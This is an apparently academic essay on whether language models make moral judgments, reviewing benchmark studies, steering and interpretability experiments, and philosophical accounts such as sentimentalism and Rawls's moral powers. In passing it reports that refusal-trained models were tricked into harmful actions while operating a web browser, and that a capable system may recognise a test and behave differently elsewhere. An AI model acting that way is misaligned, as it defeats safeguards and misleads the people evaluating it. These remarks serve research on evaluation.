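Someone who finds an injured man on the pavement notices the injury and ignores irrelevant details such as the day of the week. Most moral tests for language models require little of this selection, because the stories are short and nearly every detail in them matters. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) examines how models perform when they have to pick out the relevant details themselves.

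The first experiment used 12 stories from earlier research. Six models (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3) and members of the public listed the morally relevant features of each story, divided 100 points among them by importance and explained why each one mattered. They also gave an overall verdict and listed what other information would be useful. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. Four of the six models were significantly better than people at identifying the relevant features, and no model was significantly worse than people in any comparison. But the advantage was modest. The estimates imply that raters would prefer GPT-4o's list to a person's about 58% of the time.

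The second experiment used 12 new stories, with less morally loaded language and the important facts scattered among unimportant ones. This time Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were significantly worse than people at identifying what mattered. Raters would prefer Claude's list to a person's only about 41% of the time. The other three models did about as well as people, and none of the six differed significantly from people in giving reasons or reaching a clear conclusion.

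So some models seem to reason adequately about a harm once it has been pointed out, but are less good at finding it. We can't be sure why they did worse on the new stories. The old ones may have been in their training data, and the moral issues in the new ones were also harder to identify. In both experiments, the comparison was harder for the models because the researchers selected the best of several human answers to each story but took each model's first answer.

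*MOREBENCH* (2025) examines the steps models take to reach a verdict. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas. For each, an expert in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria that good reasoning should meet or mistakes it should avoid, 23,018 in all. In one dilemma, a school considers using an AI chess tutor. GPT-5-mini pointed out that relying on the tutor might weaken the students' own thinking and so hurt them in a coming tournament, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not make this connection.

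The researchers applied the criteria to the "thinking" that 14 models wrote before answering, using another language model to grade it. On average, the models satisfied 52.7% of the criteria about identifying relevant considerations, from 32.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 69.1% for the larger Qwen3 model. They satisfied 47.9% of those about weighing considerations against one another and 81.1% of those about avoiding harmful or illegal recommendations.

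The last figure does not necessarily show that models are especially sensitive to harm, because a model can satisfy a criterion such as "does not recommend lying to the patient" without having thought about the patient at all. The lower figures are also hard to interpret, since nobody would include every consideration that an expert might list. When experts wrote what they regarded as high-quality reasoning about 30 of the dilemmas, their reasoning scored only 0.53 to 0.55 out of 1 on the benchmark's overall measure. For several of the models, including GPT-5, the researchers could see only a summary of the thinking.

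Both studies concern moral considerations in general, including promises, fairness and suffering. They show that these models can often identify harms and count them against an act. This is sensitivity to harm in the sense that does not require feeling, though it is less consistent than the models' fluent answers suggest.

### Remorse, joy and terrified screams

Testing whether emotion plays any part in a model's verdicts is much harder. Researchers can put emotional words into a story and see whether the verdict changes, but they can't use irritating music or a dirty desk, as they have with people.

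Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, took 4,678 controversial situations from a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and added emotions to them. For example, a person buying a purebred puppy instead of adopting a shelter dog did so "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in another. Seven models rated how acceptable each version was on a scale from 1 to 7. Positive emotions mostly raised the ratings and negative ones mostly lowered them. The effect was largest for Qwen-3-8B, a small model, whose ratings rose by 1.21 points on average with a positive emotion and fell by 1.15 with a negative one. GPT-5.1's ratings rose by only 0.12 and fell by only 0.24.

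Saim and Jiang also used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, in groups of four. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it is your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. Adding an emotion sometimes led a model to rate the unreasonable claims in a group above the reasonable ones. With negative emotions, this happened in 20% of groups for Llama-3.1-8B, the worst case, and 3% for GPT-5.1.

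Four people rated 100 of the forum situations for comparison. Their average rating was 3.82 for the original versions, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one. Negative emotions lowered most models' ratings but not the people's average. Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not show the systematic shifts they found in models, but four people are too few to establish this, and one of them did show the pattern. Each person also saw all three versions of a situation and may have tried to be consistent, whereas the models rated each version separately. GPT-5.1's shifts were also no larger than the people's, though negative emotions moved its ratings in the opposite direction.

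The experiment differs from the research on disgust, in which Wheatley and Haidt tried to make the judge feel something. Here the emotion belongs to the person being judged, which can be relevant to the verdict. Slote thinks we disapprove of an act because its motive seems cold, so he would expect an act done from compassion to be judged more favorably. Compassion did produce the largest increases in acceptability, and remorse also made acts more acceptable, although it is a negative emotion. A model could treat remorse as a sign that the person knows she did wrong, as a human reader might, without feeling anything itself. This doesn't justify the reversals about deserving dinner, where the emotion gives no reason to prefer the cheater's claim.

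Vivid descriptions of suffering changed models' moral judgments in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026). The study gave 22 models dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would prevent some harm, such as killing a gang's leader to save hostages. One version added emotional details, such as terrified screams. Another spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, and a third replaced strangers with, for instance, the reader's own family. Nearly all the models became more likely to choose the rule-breaking act, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points.

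In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, the emotional details had a similar effect, averaging 10.5 points. People responded most to the change from strangers to family, while most models responded most to the explicit statement of benefits. Emotional details did not influence people in Saim and Jiang's small sample, but the two results are compatible, since a hostage's terror is a better reason to act than a puppy buyer's joy.

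Sensitivity to harm, without any feeling, can explain why the screams affected the models' answers. A lifeguard who felt nothing would also swim faster towards someone who was screaming, because he could tell from the scream how badly off she was. Similarly, a vivid description can make it clearer how much the hostages suffer, even though Sauter and Schirmer tried to keep the outcomes the same in every version.

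Sauter and Schirmer also looked inside one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each layer of the network represents the text being processed as a long list of numbers. The researchers compared these lists for the plain and emotional versions of many dilemmas, and averaged the differences to get a "direction". When they added this direction to the model's internal state as it processed new emotional dilemmas, the emotional details had more influence on its choices. Subtracting the direction removed or reversed that influence.

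This shows that something in the model that distinguishes emotional from plain versions can change its verdicts, though it need not be anything like an emotion. The researchers gave more weight in the average to dilemmas in which the emotional version had made the model more likely to break the rule, and no weight to the others. The direction may therefore partly represent a preference for breaking the rule, whatever the reason. One could test this by adding the direction to dilemmas in which the victim's suffering is a reason to keep the rule. If the direction represents concern for the victim, the model should become more likely to keep the rule.

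Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024) collected human and model responses to moral dilemmas. Whether a dilemma was framed in a personal way affected the models' answers more than people's. Some psychologists attribute this sensitivity in people to emotion, but a model may show the same pattern simply because people who felt the emotion wrote much of its training text, so we should be careful about inferring feeling from a pattern of answers.

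### One mechanism for theft, rudeness and risk

If accepting a norm is part of moral judgment, it would help to know whether models process moral norms differently from other norms. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tested this in 14 fairly small versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. When a model continues "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "wrong" rather than "justified", researchers can find parts of the network that influence this choice. But those parts might respond to the moral content of the phrase, to any evaluation of conduct, or only to the word "morally".

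To separate these possibilities, Liga and his colleagues wrote pairs of phrases that differed in only a few words, with one phrase describing a better act, thing or situation than the other. A moral pair might contrast comforting a crying child with mocking one. Other pairs concerned prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or the quality of evidence, and others described things or situations without judging anyone's conduct. Five annotators who did not know the study's purpose checked which standard each pair involved, after which the researchers kept 227 pairs. They showed the models every pair with and without the word "morally".

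The researchers focused on attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. In each model they found ten heads that strongly influenced moral answers. They then took a head's output for one phrase in a pair, copied it into the model while it processed the other phrase, and measured how much the answer changed.

These heads were no more important for moral pairs than for pairs about prudence or manners. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on the other normative pairs, was 1.00 when the prompt contained "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. But switching them off while the models considered 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a standard set of moral test cases, reduced the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37 to 39%. Switching off ten randomly chosen heads reduced it by 1 to 3%.

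The heads also failed to distinguish good or bad luck from good or bad conduct. In 58 additional pairs, something good or bad simply happened to a person. When the word "morally" was left out, the heads accounted for as large a share of the effect on these pairs as on pairs that differed in someone's conduct. This looks rather like the mechanism that Nichols accused Blair of describing, which reacts to bad events but does not identify wrongdoing.

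The models have the information needed to distinguish kinds of norm. After seeing five examples, they correctly completed "is a matter of" with one of the five standards in 81 to 92% of cases. Removing the internal direction associated with moral words reduced the preference for the morally better phrase by 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models where this was tried, and reduced other preferences by less or not at all. So the category makes a small contribution to the verdict. In their answers, the models also often gave more weight to a harm to others than to the same harm to oneself, which is part of what separates morality from prudence.

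Sackris, who denies that people have a special process for moral judgments, would presumably welcome these findings. But a similar mechanism in a language model is not evidence about human minds. The largest model tested also had only 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), probably far fewer than leading models have, and the models completed text instead of answering as chatbots.

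Yu, Yi and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026). They used moral foundations theory, which Haidt helped develop and which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They collected about 200 scenarios for each concern and, citing Turiel, used breaches of convention as a comparison. They then looked inside 14 models for directions that separated each concern from the others or from convention, and tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled.

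All five concerns had a recognisable direction in all seven models that had gone through only the first phase of training. The separation was sometimes slight. The researchers report that it always exceeded 0.55 on a measure where 0.5 is chance, so in the weakest cases a post about a given concern might score higher than a comparison post only slightly more than half the time. The second phase of training changed directions that already existed. For example, it strengthened the one for care in Llama-3.1-8B and weakened all five in Qwen2.5-7B.

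The directions also influence what models say. When the researchers strengthened a direction, the model's answers to a questionnaire moved towards the corresponding concern. This shift was roughly regular in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern. Yu and colleagues conclude that models do more than imitate moral language, and that morality has several dimensions, contrary to theories like Gray and Schein's that reduce it to harm.

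The two studies are compatible. A model may use the same mechanism to evaluate a theft and a rude remark, and still represent elsewhere that the theft is a moral matter.

The wider conclusions of Yu and colleagues are less secure. Posts about treason and posts about cruelty differ in subject, so a network could separate them even if people condemned both for the harm they do. A model can also represent that a post is about loyalty without treating loyalty as binding on anyone, just as the Buddhist sociologist can recognise a Presbyterian rule. The questionnaire results are stronger evidence, because they show that the directions affect a model's answers about moral statements. But a model whose answers give loyalty more weight may still not accept it as a norm for conduct.

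### The missing teacher question

No study has come to light that asks language models the question Turiel began asking children half a century ago, whether pushing would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Some research comes fairly close. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Eyal Aharoni, who also led the study of 109 offenders, and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers about moral and conventional transgressions with people's, but they studied how human raters regard those answers. Yu and colleagues used the distinction between morality and convention to sort their scenarios, but did not ask whether an authority could make a harmful act acceptable.

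Researchers often give models questionnaires with statements about authority, for example that a soldier should obey orders he disagrees with, or that children need to learn respect. Agreeing with these statements does not show whether moral judgment depends on accepting authority, because someone may think that a soldier should generally obey but that torture is wrong even when a general orders it.

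Research on whether models carry out harmful instructions may include relevant results, but obedience differs from judgment. If Gibbard is right about Milgram's volunteers, many of them kept giving shocks while accepting that they should stop. A model that follows a harmful order might still describe the act as wrong, and another might refuse only because its developers rewarded refusals.

A model's answers about pushing and pajamas would be weak evidence, because Turiel's examples have appeared in many articles and textbooks, and its training data may well include what a normal child is supposed to say. An experimenter would need unfamiliar acts and institutions, as well as a case like the hot stove, where the act remains a bad idea even with permission but nobody would think it immoral.

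### Changing a verdict for good and bad reasons

Accepting a norm should affect how firmly a person holds her moral judgments. The onlooker should change her mind if she learns that the push moved the boy away from a falling branch. But if she changes it because somebody rephrases the question or keeps telling her that pushing is fun, we may doubt that she ever accepted the norm.

Mere changes of wording have often affected models' moral judgments. According to Kilov and colleagues, Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman (2022) found that models could outscore people on an ethics test and still make mistakes that people rarely make, and that rewording a case without altering its moral content could reverse the models' verdicts. That study predates ChatGPT's more capable successors, but Sauter and Schirmer mention later studies in which paraphrases and even trivial formatting changes also affected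 models' moral answers.

To keep such effects out of their results, Sauter and Schirmer put each dilemma to a model 60 times, using three phrasings of the question and both orders of the two options, and averaged the answers. In the plain versions, 19 of the 22 models generally favoured keeping the moral rule. But models strongly inclined to keep it shifted about as much as the others when the story changed. We therefore can't predict much from a model's firm verdict on a familiar sort of dilemma about how it will respond once someone adds a detail.

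Some of these shifts may be reasonable. A woman can accept that people ought not to break the law and still think she may smuggle medicine for her dying child. For Joyce, a moral demand must apply to people regardless of what they want, but it can have exceptions. A shift counts against endorsement only if it comes from something that the model would not, on consideration, treat as relevant.

*Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) tested how easily models that take pictures as well as text can be led to change their moral verdicts. Manipulative or persuasive text changed the verdicts more readily than alterations to the pictures did. Verdicts about society, which often depend on justice, authority or liberty, changed most often. Verdicts about personal matters and dealings between individuals were more stable, and the researchers think this is because those cases usually involve a concrete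 harm.

If these findings are right, the models change their verdicts about visible harm less readily than verdicts that depend on abstract norms. People may well waver more about liberty than about a punch, too. Some of the changes may also have been reasonable, since some of the added justifications could have been good ones. We would want to know how much more often a model changes its verdict in response to a bad argument than to a good one, and the overall rate of change does not show that.

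Another way to look for settled views is to have a model answer the same questions in many different roles. *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* (2024) did this with moral questionnaires, using models including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. The study counts an answer as a very strong belief if the model gave it at least 90% of the time. This is an odd measure of endorsement, because an actor who plays a thief should say in character that stealing is fine, whatever he believes. A model that gives the same answer in every role may have a settled view, or it may be bad at playing roles.

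*Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, by Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, compared the abstract principles that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed with their judgments about particular cases, and found that the two did not match. "Hypocrisy" may be too strong a word. A hypocrite accepts a norm, or at least pretends to, and makes an exception for himself. A model may instead produce different text for the two kinds of question, without any one norm behind both answers. The mismatch is a problem for the view that these models accept the principles they state, though many people also endorse honesty in general and approve of most of the lies they hear about.

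None of these tests measures conduct, although accepting a norm is supposed to guide what a person does. Kilov and colleagues cite research in which models trained to refuse harmful requests were easily tricked into carrying them out when operating a web browser. Perhaps the models had learned to refuse in conversation, but this did not carry over to actions such as clicking a button. If a child says "no pushing" in front of the teacher but pushes in the corridor, we would wonder whether she accepts the rule, though she might accept it and be weak-willed. With a model, there is also the possibility that its behaviour in one setting has little to do with its behaviour in the other.

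### What people think of the answers

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes a study in which 501 American adults rated GPT-3.5's moral explanations as more morally correct and more trustworthy than other people's.

These ratings show what the raters valued in an explanation, which may have included its length, calm tone or good grammar. Kilov and colleagues admit that style could also have influenced the people who compared answers in their experiments. Those raters judged the professional philosophers no better than other members of the public. Philosophers may have no special skill in everyday dilemmas, or the raters may have failed to recognise it.

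People's approval of a model's replies is not good evidence that the model is making moral judgments. Developers usually train models to give replies that raters prefer, so other raters will probably like those replies too, whether or not the model is making moral judgments.

People's beliefs about an answer's source may also affect how they judge it. In the study by Garcia and colleagues, 230 participants judged whether each response came from an AI and how much they agreed with it. Asking both questions is sensible because someone who thinks machines know nothing about morality may reject an argument from an AI that they would have accepted from a person.

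### Imitation and the facsimile problem

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Nature, 2026), Julia Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. A model could perform well by imitating moral reasoning. They call the difficulty of telling performance and competence apart the facsimile problem.

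Kilov and colleagues make a similar point with arithmetic. A program might perfectly predict how people will answer a set of questions, including the false answer that dividing always makes a number smaller. It would accurately represent people's beliefs about division but be bad at dividing. Likewise, a language model that agrees with most people about which acts are wrong may have learned only what most people say.

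A language model's success on a moral task can be hard to interpret. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) gave Google's LaMDA model written versions of experiments from developmental psychology. LaMDA did best on social and moral tasks, with an average score of 4.33, against 1.34 for causal reasoning. It reached the highest possible score only on the task with the helper and the hinderer. The study suggests that children may learn the core of social and moral understanding largely through language. But LaMDA could have learned the expected answer from accounts of Hamlin's experiment, which had been famous for years, or from stories in which readers are supposed to prefer the helper. The babies in the 37 laboratories, who could not have learned the answer by reading, did not clearly prefer either character.

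To deal with the problem, Haas and her colleagues recommend both adversarial tests, which try to expose a model that relies on superficial resemblances, and confirmatory tests, which look for evidence that a model responds to the right considerations. An adversarial test needs a case that looks like a familiar wrong but isn't one, or the reverse. Suppose a girl pushes a boy on a swing harder and harder while he shrieks. If he is shrieking with delight and asking for more, she has done nothing wrong, although the story includes pushing and screaming. In a confirmatory test, the experimenter could then change only what matters, so that the boy begs her to stop and she carries on. The model's verdict should change in response, but not when the experimenter changes an irrelevant detail, such as giving the girl a red coat.

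By this standard, the existing evidence is mixed. Kilov's new stories come close to an adversarial test, and three of the six models did worse than people at identifying what mattered in them. The claims about dinner in Saim and Jiang's study work like a confirmatory test because they vary only in the reason for expecting the dinner. Irrelevant emotions reversed small models' verdicts quite often but rarely reversed GPT-5.1's.

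Looking inside the network can help distinguish a model that reasons from one that imitates, since the two may produce the same answers through different processes. But this method can also mislead. Liga and colleagues examined internal features that seemed to separate moral from neutral prompts, and found that most responded mainly to the word "morally" or "ethically" at the end of the prompt. Without the comparison prompts, a researcher could easily have mistaken features that detect a word for evidence that the model grasps the concept.

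Haas and her colleagues raise two further difficulties. The first is that moral decisions depend on many considerations at once, some of them not moral, so a model can respond properly to one and ignore another. The second is that models have users all over the world who disagree about morality, so a single list of correct answers can't serve as the standard. A test of whether a model makes moral judgments at all can partly avoid the second difficulty, because an incorrect judgment can still be a moral judgment. But the tester still has to decide which considerations are relevant, and people in Bhubaneswar and Chicago would disagree about that.

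Failing an adversarial test does not prove that a model is merely imitating. People also give different answers when an experimenter changes the order of the questions, and we don't conclude that they have no moral views. Passing is weaker evidence against imitation once the test is public, because developers may train later models on it. But if a model kept track of consent through hundreds of new cases like that of the boy on the swing, and ignored the coats, it would be hard to say what could make its sensitivity to consent a mere facsimile. Its expressions of guilt could still be a facsimile, because a model can say that it would feel terrible about pushing the boy without feeling anything.

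## Which conception should decide whether language models make moral judgments?

A manager asks a language model to write anonymous messages to frighten an employee, Dana, into resigning, and adds that head office has approved the plan. The model declines, replying that the messages would terrify Dana and that head office's approval does not make them acceptable.

This answer fits the pattern that Turiel's interviewers counted as moral, because it cites harm and sets permission aside. But the developer may have trained the model never to write threats, whatever a user tells it, and the refusal would then depend on the developer's authority rather than head office's. Similarly, a child who refuses to push someone off a swing, although her friend says it is fine, may be thinking of what the teacher said. An experimenter would therefore need to vary the developer's permission too, perhaps by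 changing the written instructions the model receives before the conversation starts.

### What each view asks of the model

| Conception | What the model must have | What would be evidence of it | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional harm-sensitivity | A disposition to detect that Dana would suffer and to respond against it | It writes similar messages for a horror game that Dana has asked to play, but declines a politely worded request that would hurt her just as much | Whether it treats hurting her as wrong or only as something to avoid |
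| Felt empathy | Fear or distress that it feels because Dana would feel it | There is no agreed test, and the model's own reports are weak evidence because it learned from people's descriptions of their feelings | Whether it feels anything |
| Rules backed by affect | A rule against intimidation, and an affective response to distress that gives the rule its special force | When researchers suppress an internal state that responds to distress, the model gives way to permission but can still state the rule | Whether that state is an emotion or only information about distress |
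| Acceptance of authoritative norms | A norm against intimidation that it takes to bind the manager and itself, whatever anyone wants or permits | It applies the norm to its own actions and to unlikeable victims, and makes exceptions only for good reasons | Whether one norm lies behind this conduct or many separate habits |
| Reflective endorsement | The ability to ask whether the norm deserves acceptance, and to act on the answer | Good arguments against the norm change its later conduct, and bad ones do not | Whether the reflection that it writes down produces the change |

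Harm-sensitivity is the easiest of these to test, but it doesn't account for disagreement about what is permissible. The manager wants the messages because he knows they will terrify Dana, so he and the model agree about the harm. If the model only detects her suffering and avoids contributing to it, its aim conflicts with his, but the two don't disagree about whether he may send the messages. For that, the model must also accept a norm that forbids sending them.

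The test for rules backed by affect comes from Nichols's prediction that a rule without feeling behind it will seem merely conventional. Part of the experiment is already possible, because researchers have altered one model's internal state to change how strongly emotional details influence its choices. They would still need to test whether the same change makes the model more willing to accept head office's permission.

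If the manager keeps insisting and the model eventually writes the messages, this would not prove that the model never accepted the norm, as with Milgram's volunteers. We would have to know how it judges the messages when nobody is pressing it to write them.

A model's written reasoning may be poor evidence of reflection. The model may write several paragraphs about why intimidation is wrong before it declines, but those paragraphs may have had little to do with the decision. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) cites studies in which a model's written reasoning did not always cause the action it selected. People also invent reasons for what they have already decided, so these findings do not prove that models cannot reflect.

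### Is sentimentalism the easier standard?

Sentimentalism seems to set a lower standard than its rivals, since it might count small children and perhaps some animals as making moral judgments. A rat that frees its cage-mate, for example, may feel something for the other rat without having any norm. But sentimentalism may set the higher standard for machines, since a language model may follow a norm without feeling anything.

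If the feeling has to be conscious, nobody knows how to establish that a model has it. Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, in *Crocodile Tears*, hold that AI models cannot feel pity, disgust or guilt, so they define moral sensitivity in a machine as the ability to detect that a situation raises a moral issue. This avoids the problem and gives researchers something to test, but the standard is no longer sentimentalist, since the tired lifeguard would meet it too.

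A sentimentalist could instead say that emotions need not be conscious. Suppose Dana's fear triggers a state in the model that directs its processing towards her situation, persists when the manager changes the subject, and makes the model less likely to help him later. Someone who counts this state as concern can say the model meets a sentimentalist standard, but anyone who thinks concern must be felt will say the model only reproduces the effects of concern.

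Howells-Whitaker and Lazar show how a norm-based standard could work without requiring feeling. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that a person counts as a full and equal member of society if she has two "moral powers". One is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of a good life. The other, which matters more here, is the capacity for a sense of justice. Someone with it can understand principles of justice, apply them and be moved to act from them, not merely in accordance with them.

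Understanding and applying principles are intellectual abilities, and it is fairly easy to accept that neither requires feeling. This is harder to accept about being moved by principles, because that involves desire. Some philosophers think that to desire something is partly to be disposed to feel pleasure at the thought of getting it, which would exclude a machine without feelings. Others think it is enough to be disposed to bring the thing about. Rawls wanted people with different theories of the mind to be able to accept his account of persons, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that he therefore could not build the first theory into it.

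They also explain what it takes to act from a principle. Rawls contrasted citizens who are committed to justice with those who comply only while it suits them. On their reading, he worried that the second group would abandon justice once they became powerful enough, not that they lacked warm feelings about it. A machine would therefore act from a principle if it kept to it across the whole range of circumstances, including those in which breaking it would benefit the machine.

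This seems too broad, because a disposition can be very reliable without involving a norm. A man with a severe phobia of knives will not stab anyone, however much he would gain, but his phobia is not a commitment to the rule against stabbing, since it would make him just as reluctant to cut bread. To count as accepting a norm, the model should also respond to the norm's purpose, so that it declines to frighten Dana but writes the horror game. This further condition does not obviously require feeling either.

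Some other norm-based views do involve feeling. Gibbard thinks that moral judgment involves accepting norms for guilt and resentment, and that accepting them includes some tendency to feel accordingly. Hare requires the judge to be willing to be treated the same way if she were in the victim's position, and it is unclear what this means for a model that has no job to lose and perhaps cannot be frightened. Joyce's condition is easier for a machine to meet, since it requires only the thought that a demand is inescapable and authoritative. So sentimentalism requires less thought than most of its rivals, but it is easier for a model to satisfy only if unconscious states can count as emotions.

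### Who thinks that models judge morally?

Fu (2023) argues in *Do we have a unified moral faculty?* that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, already engages in moral cognition. Fu uses Sripada and Stich's model of how people acquire and apply norms. Under this model, a system must detect signs that a norm is relevant, infer what the norm is, store it, recognise new cases that fall under it, and produce motivation to comply with it or make others comply.

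Fu then tried ChatGPT on several cases. In one, a kindergarten teacher has a single piece of candy and must choose between one child and five others in another room. The wording imitates the trolley problem, but ChatGPT advised the teacher on how to be fair to all the children instead of treating the choice as a matter of life and death. In another, the user described committing plagiarism. ChatGPT identified the plagiarism, called it wrong and suggested retracting the paper and apologising.

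These answers are good evidence that the system could recognise norms and apply them to cases it had probably not seen in exactly this form. They are weaker evidence of motivation. Fu counts advice that encourages users to comply as evidence of motivation, but a road sign also encourages drivers to slow down, and it has no motivation.

Fu's comparison of two versions of GPT-4 is closer to the case of Dana. Given a request about killing people, the early version identified the violent content but answered anyway. The version that OpenAI released declined and objected to the harm. Fu argues that the early version detected a norm without complying with it, and that human feedback added the compliance. The two versions were disposed to act differently, but we cannot tell from this whether the released version had come to accept a norm against killing or had only learned which requests to refuse.

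Fu does not think that the system judges as people do, because it has no emotions or agency of its own. Fu also does not think that moral cognition makes the system responsible. Because many people build and use these systems, responsibility might have to work as it does for groups.

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that a system without feelings cannot be a moral agent. She imagines beings that have no experiences but act exactly as we do, such as by giving to charity and apologising for their mistakes. In her view, such a being could not understand what it means to inflict pain, because it has never felt pain. It might have a list of values ranked by numerical weights, but nothing on the list would matter to it. She concludes that beings who cannot feel cannot value anything, and therefore cannot act for moral reasons.

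Someone may be able to understand a wrong without having felt the harm it does. A man born deaf can judge that his neighbour wrongs people by drumming at midnight, because he knows that the noise keeps them awake and that they have asked the neighbour to stop. Véliz could answer that the man has at least lost sleep himself, whereas the model has never suffered. But this difference may affect how well someone grasps the badness of suffering more than whether she can judge that causing it is wrong. The theft that the pickpocket's victim never notices, for instance, is wrong although it causes no suffering.

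Véliz also says that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, since one can only program it. Her article appeared before ChatGPT, and her claim is no longer true in an everyday sense. If the manager explains that Dana is an actress who needs the messages for a rehearsal, the model may well write them. Véliz could reply that the explanation is just another input and that nothing about Dana matters to the model. But her argument would then depend on what it takes for something to matter, not on whether reasons can change what the system does.

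In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) objected instead to weapons that select and attack people without a human decision. One of their two objections was that no list of rules can capture human moral judgment, so a machine that follows such a list cannot reproduce it. This objection has less force against language models, which learn from examples rather than consult a list of rules that somebody wrote.

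Their other objection was that even if a machine always chose correctly, it could not choose for the right reasons. A drone might hold its fire over a school only because somebody had removed the school from its target list. That would make its choice morally worse in one respect than a pilot's decision to spare the children. However, why someone acts is separate from whether she has made a moral judgment. A cashier may judge that stealing is wrong but refrain only because of the camera above the till. To use this objection against the refusing model, a critic would have to show that the model cannot treat anything as a reason, not merely that it refuses for a poor one.

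Other researchers ask for better evidence before deciding. Haas and her colleagues, who distinguished moral performance from moral competence, do not claim that a model could never be competent. One of those colleagues, Joshua May, the rationalist who doubts that moral judgment requires emotion, does not believe current AI systems have moral competence but thinks future ones might, according to his university's news service (UAB Reporter, 2026). He thinks people who speak of a model's "moral expertise" assume an ability that nobody can yet test for.

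Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also deny that present systems have Rawls's two powers, and they doubt that the type of neural network behind today's language models will ever have them on its own. They expect developers would have to design for these powers deliberately. So the people most willing in principle to do without feeling do not say that the refusing model already meets their standard. But their standard is for being a person with a claim to equal treatment, and a model might make moral judgments long before it met that standard.

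### Holding people and models to one standard

It may seem unfair to demand more of a model than of a person. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that we cannot fairly require AI systems to prove their motives, since we cannot prove our own. As Kant observed, nobody can be certain even in her own case whether she acted from duty or merely in line with it. Rawls supposes that citizens have the right kind of motivation without asking anyone to verify it.

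They are right about proof, but we normally judge people on weaker evidence, and we have a lot of it. Suppose one of Dana's colleagues tells the manager that the messages would terrify her. We assume he knows what terror is because he has presumably been afraid, and that he understands blame because people blamed him as a child when he frightened someone. We can conclude less from the same sentence when a model writes it, because the model learned from an enormous amount of text in which people write such things. We can apply the same standard to both and still need more evidence about the model.

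Some evidence is easier to get from a model. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that researchers can run it through variations of a situation that they could not arrange for a person. For instance, they could place it in the majority in one simulated vote and the minority in another, and see whether it supports fair rules in both. They could also check whether its internal representation of a principle affects its behaviour. However, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge that a capable system may recognise a test and behave differently elsewhere.

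A very high or very low standard also has consequences when applied to everybody. If the model makes no moral judgment because it has never examined its norms, then neither does the four-year-old at the swing. If detecting and avoiding harm is enough, then Masserman's monkeys judged it wrong to pull the chain, and we would have trouble excluding a table saw with a sensor that stops the blade when it touches skin. A critic can consistently accept these consequences, but one who applies the high standard to models and the low one to toddlers needs to explain why.

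### Is the psychopath a fair comparison?

The swindler discussed earlier says that robbing an old woman is wrong and then robs her without a qualm. Many philosophers would say that he has made a moral judgment, although he feels almost nothing for his victim. If a lack of empathy does not prevent him from making moral judgments, it is hard to see why it should prevent a language model from making them.

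This is a fair argument against anyone who accepts the swindler's judgment as moral but rejects the model's only because the model lacks empathy. It will not persuade someone who thinks the swindler is only reporting what others call wrong, or who agrees with Kumar that the swindler makes at most a proto moral judgment. The research on offenders did not settle which description is correct, so the swindler's case is an uncertain basis for an argument about machines.

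The swindler also differs from the model in what he has felt. Even a psychopath has some feelings, but a model may never have felt anything, which would make it a more extreme case than any person psychologists have tested. A sentimentalist can therefore say that the swindler has felt enough to learn what "wrong" means and the model has not.

The swindler and the model both give the right answer, but the swindler takes the money and the model declines to write the messages. An internalist who doubts the swindler's sincerity because his judgment does not move him has no such reason to doubt the model, if a disposition to refuse counts as motivation. Someone who cares more about motivation than feeling could therefore consistently accept the model's judgment and reject the swindler's, while someone who cares more about feeling could do the reverse. The comparison is mainly useful for showing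 which of the two a person thinks is necessary.

### Can a trained disposition be the model's own?

Véliz describes a robot that offers to carry a woman's heavy groceries. She says the woman's struggle is an instruction for the robot, not a reason. One might say the same about Dana. The developers wanted a model that refuses such requests and trained it until it did, so perhaps the norm is theirs.

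One reply is that we train children too. A woman who would never steal probably owes this to parents who scolded her for taking her brother's toys, long before she was able to agree to their methods. We do not conclude that the norm belongs to her parents rather than to her. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar similarly compare training AI systems with citizens' moral education.

A critic may answer that the two kinds of training differ. A child has desires that conflict with her parents' rules, she can ask why the rules exist, and she may reject them when she grows up. A training algorithm changes the model without the model's agreement. But much of early upbringing, such as the punishment and imitation that Prinz describes, also works without a child's agreement. And a user can give a trained model reasons, which may change what it does at least for the rest of a conversation.

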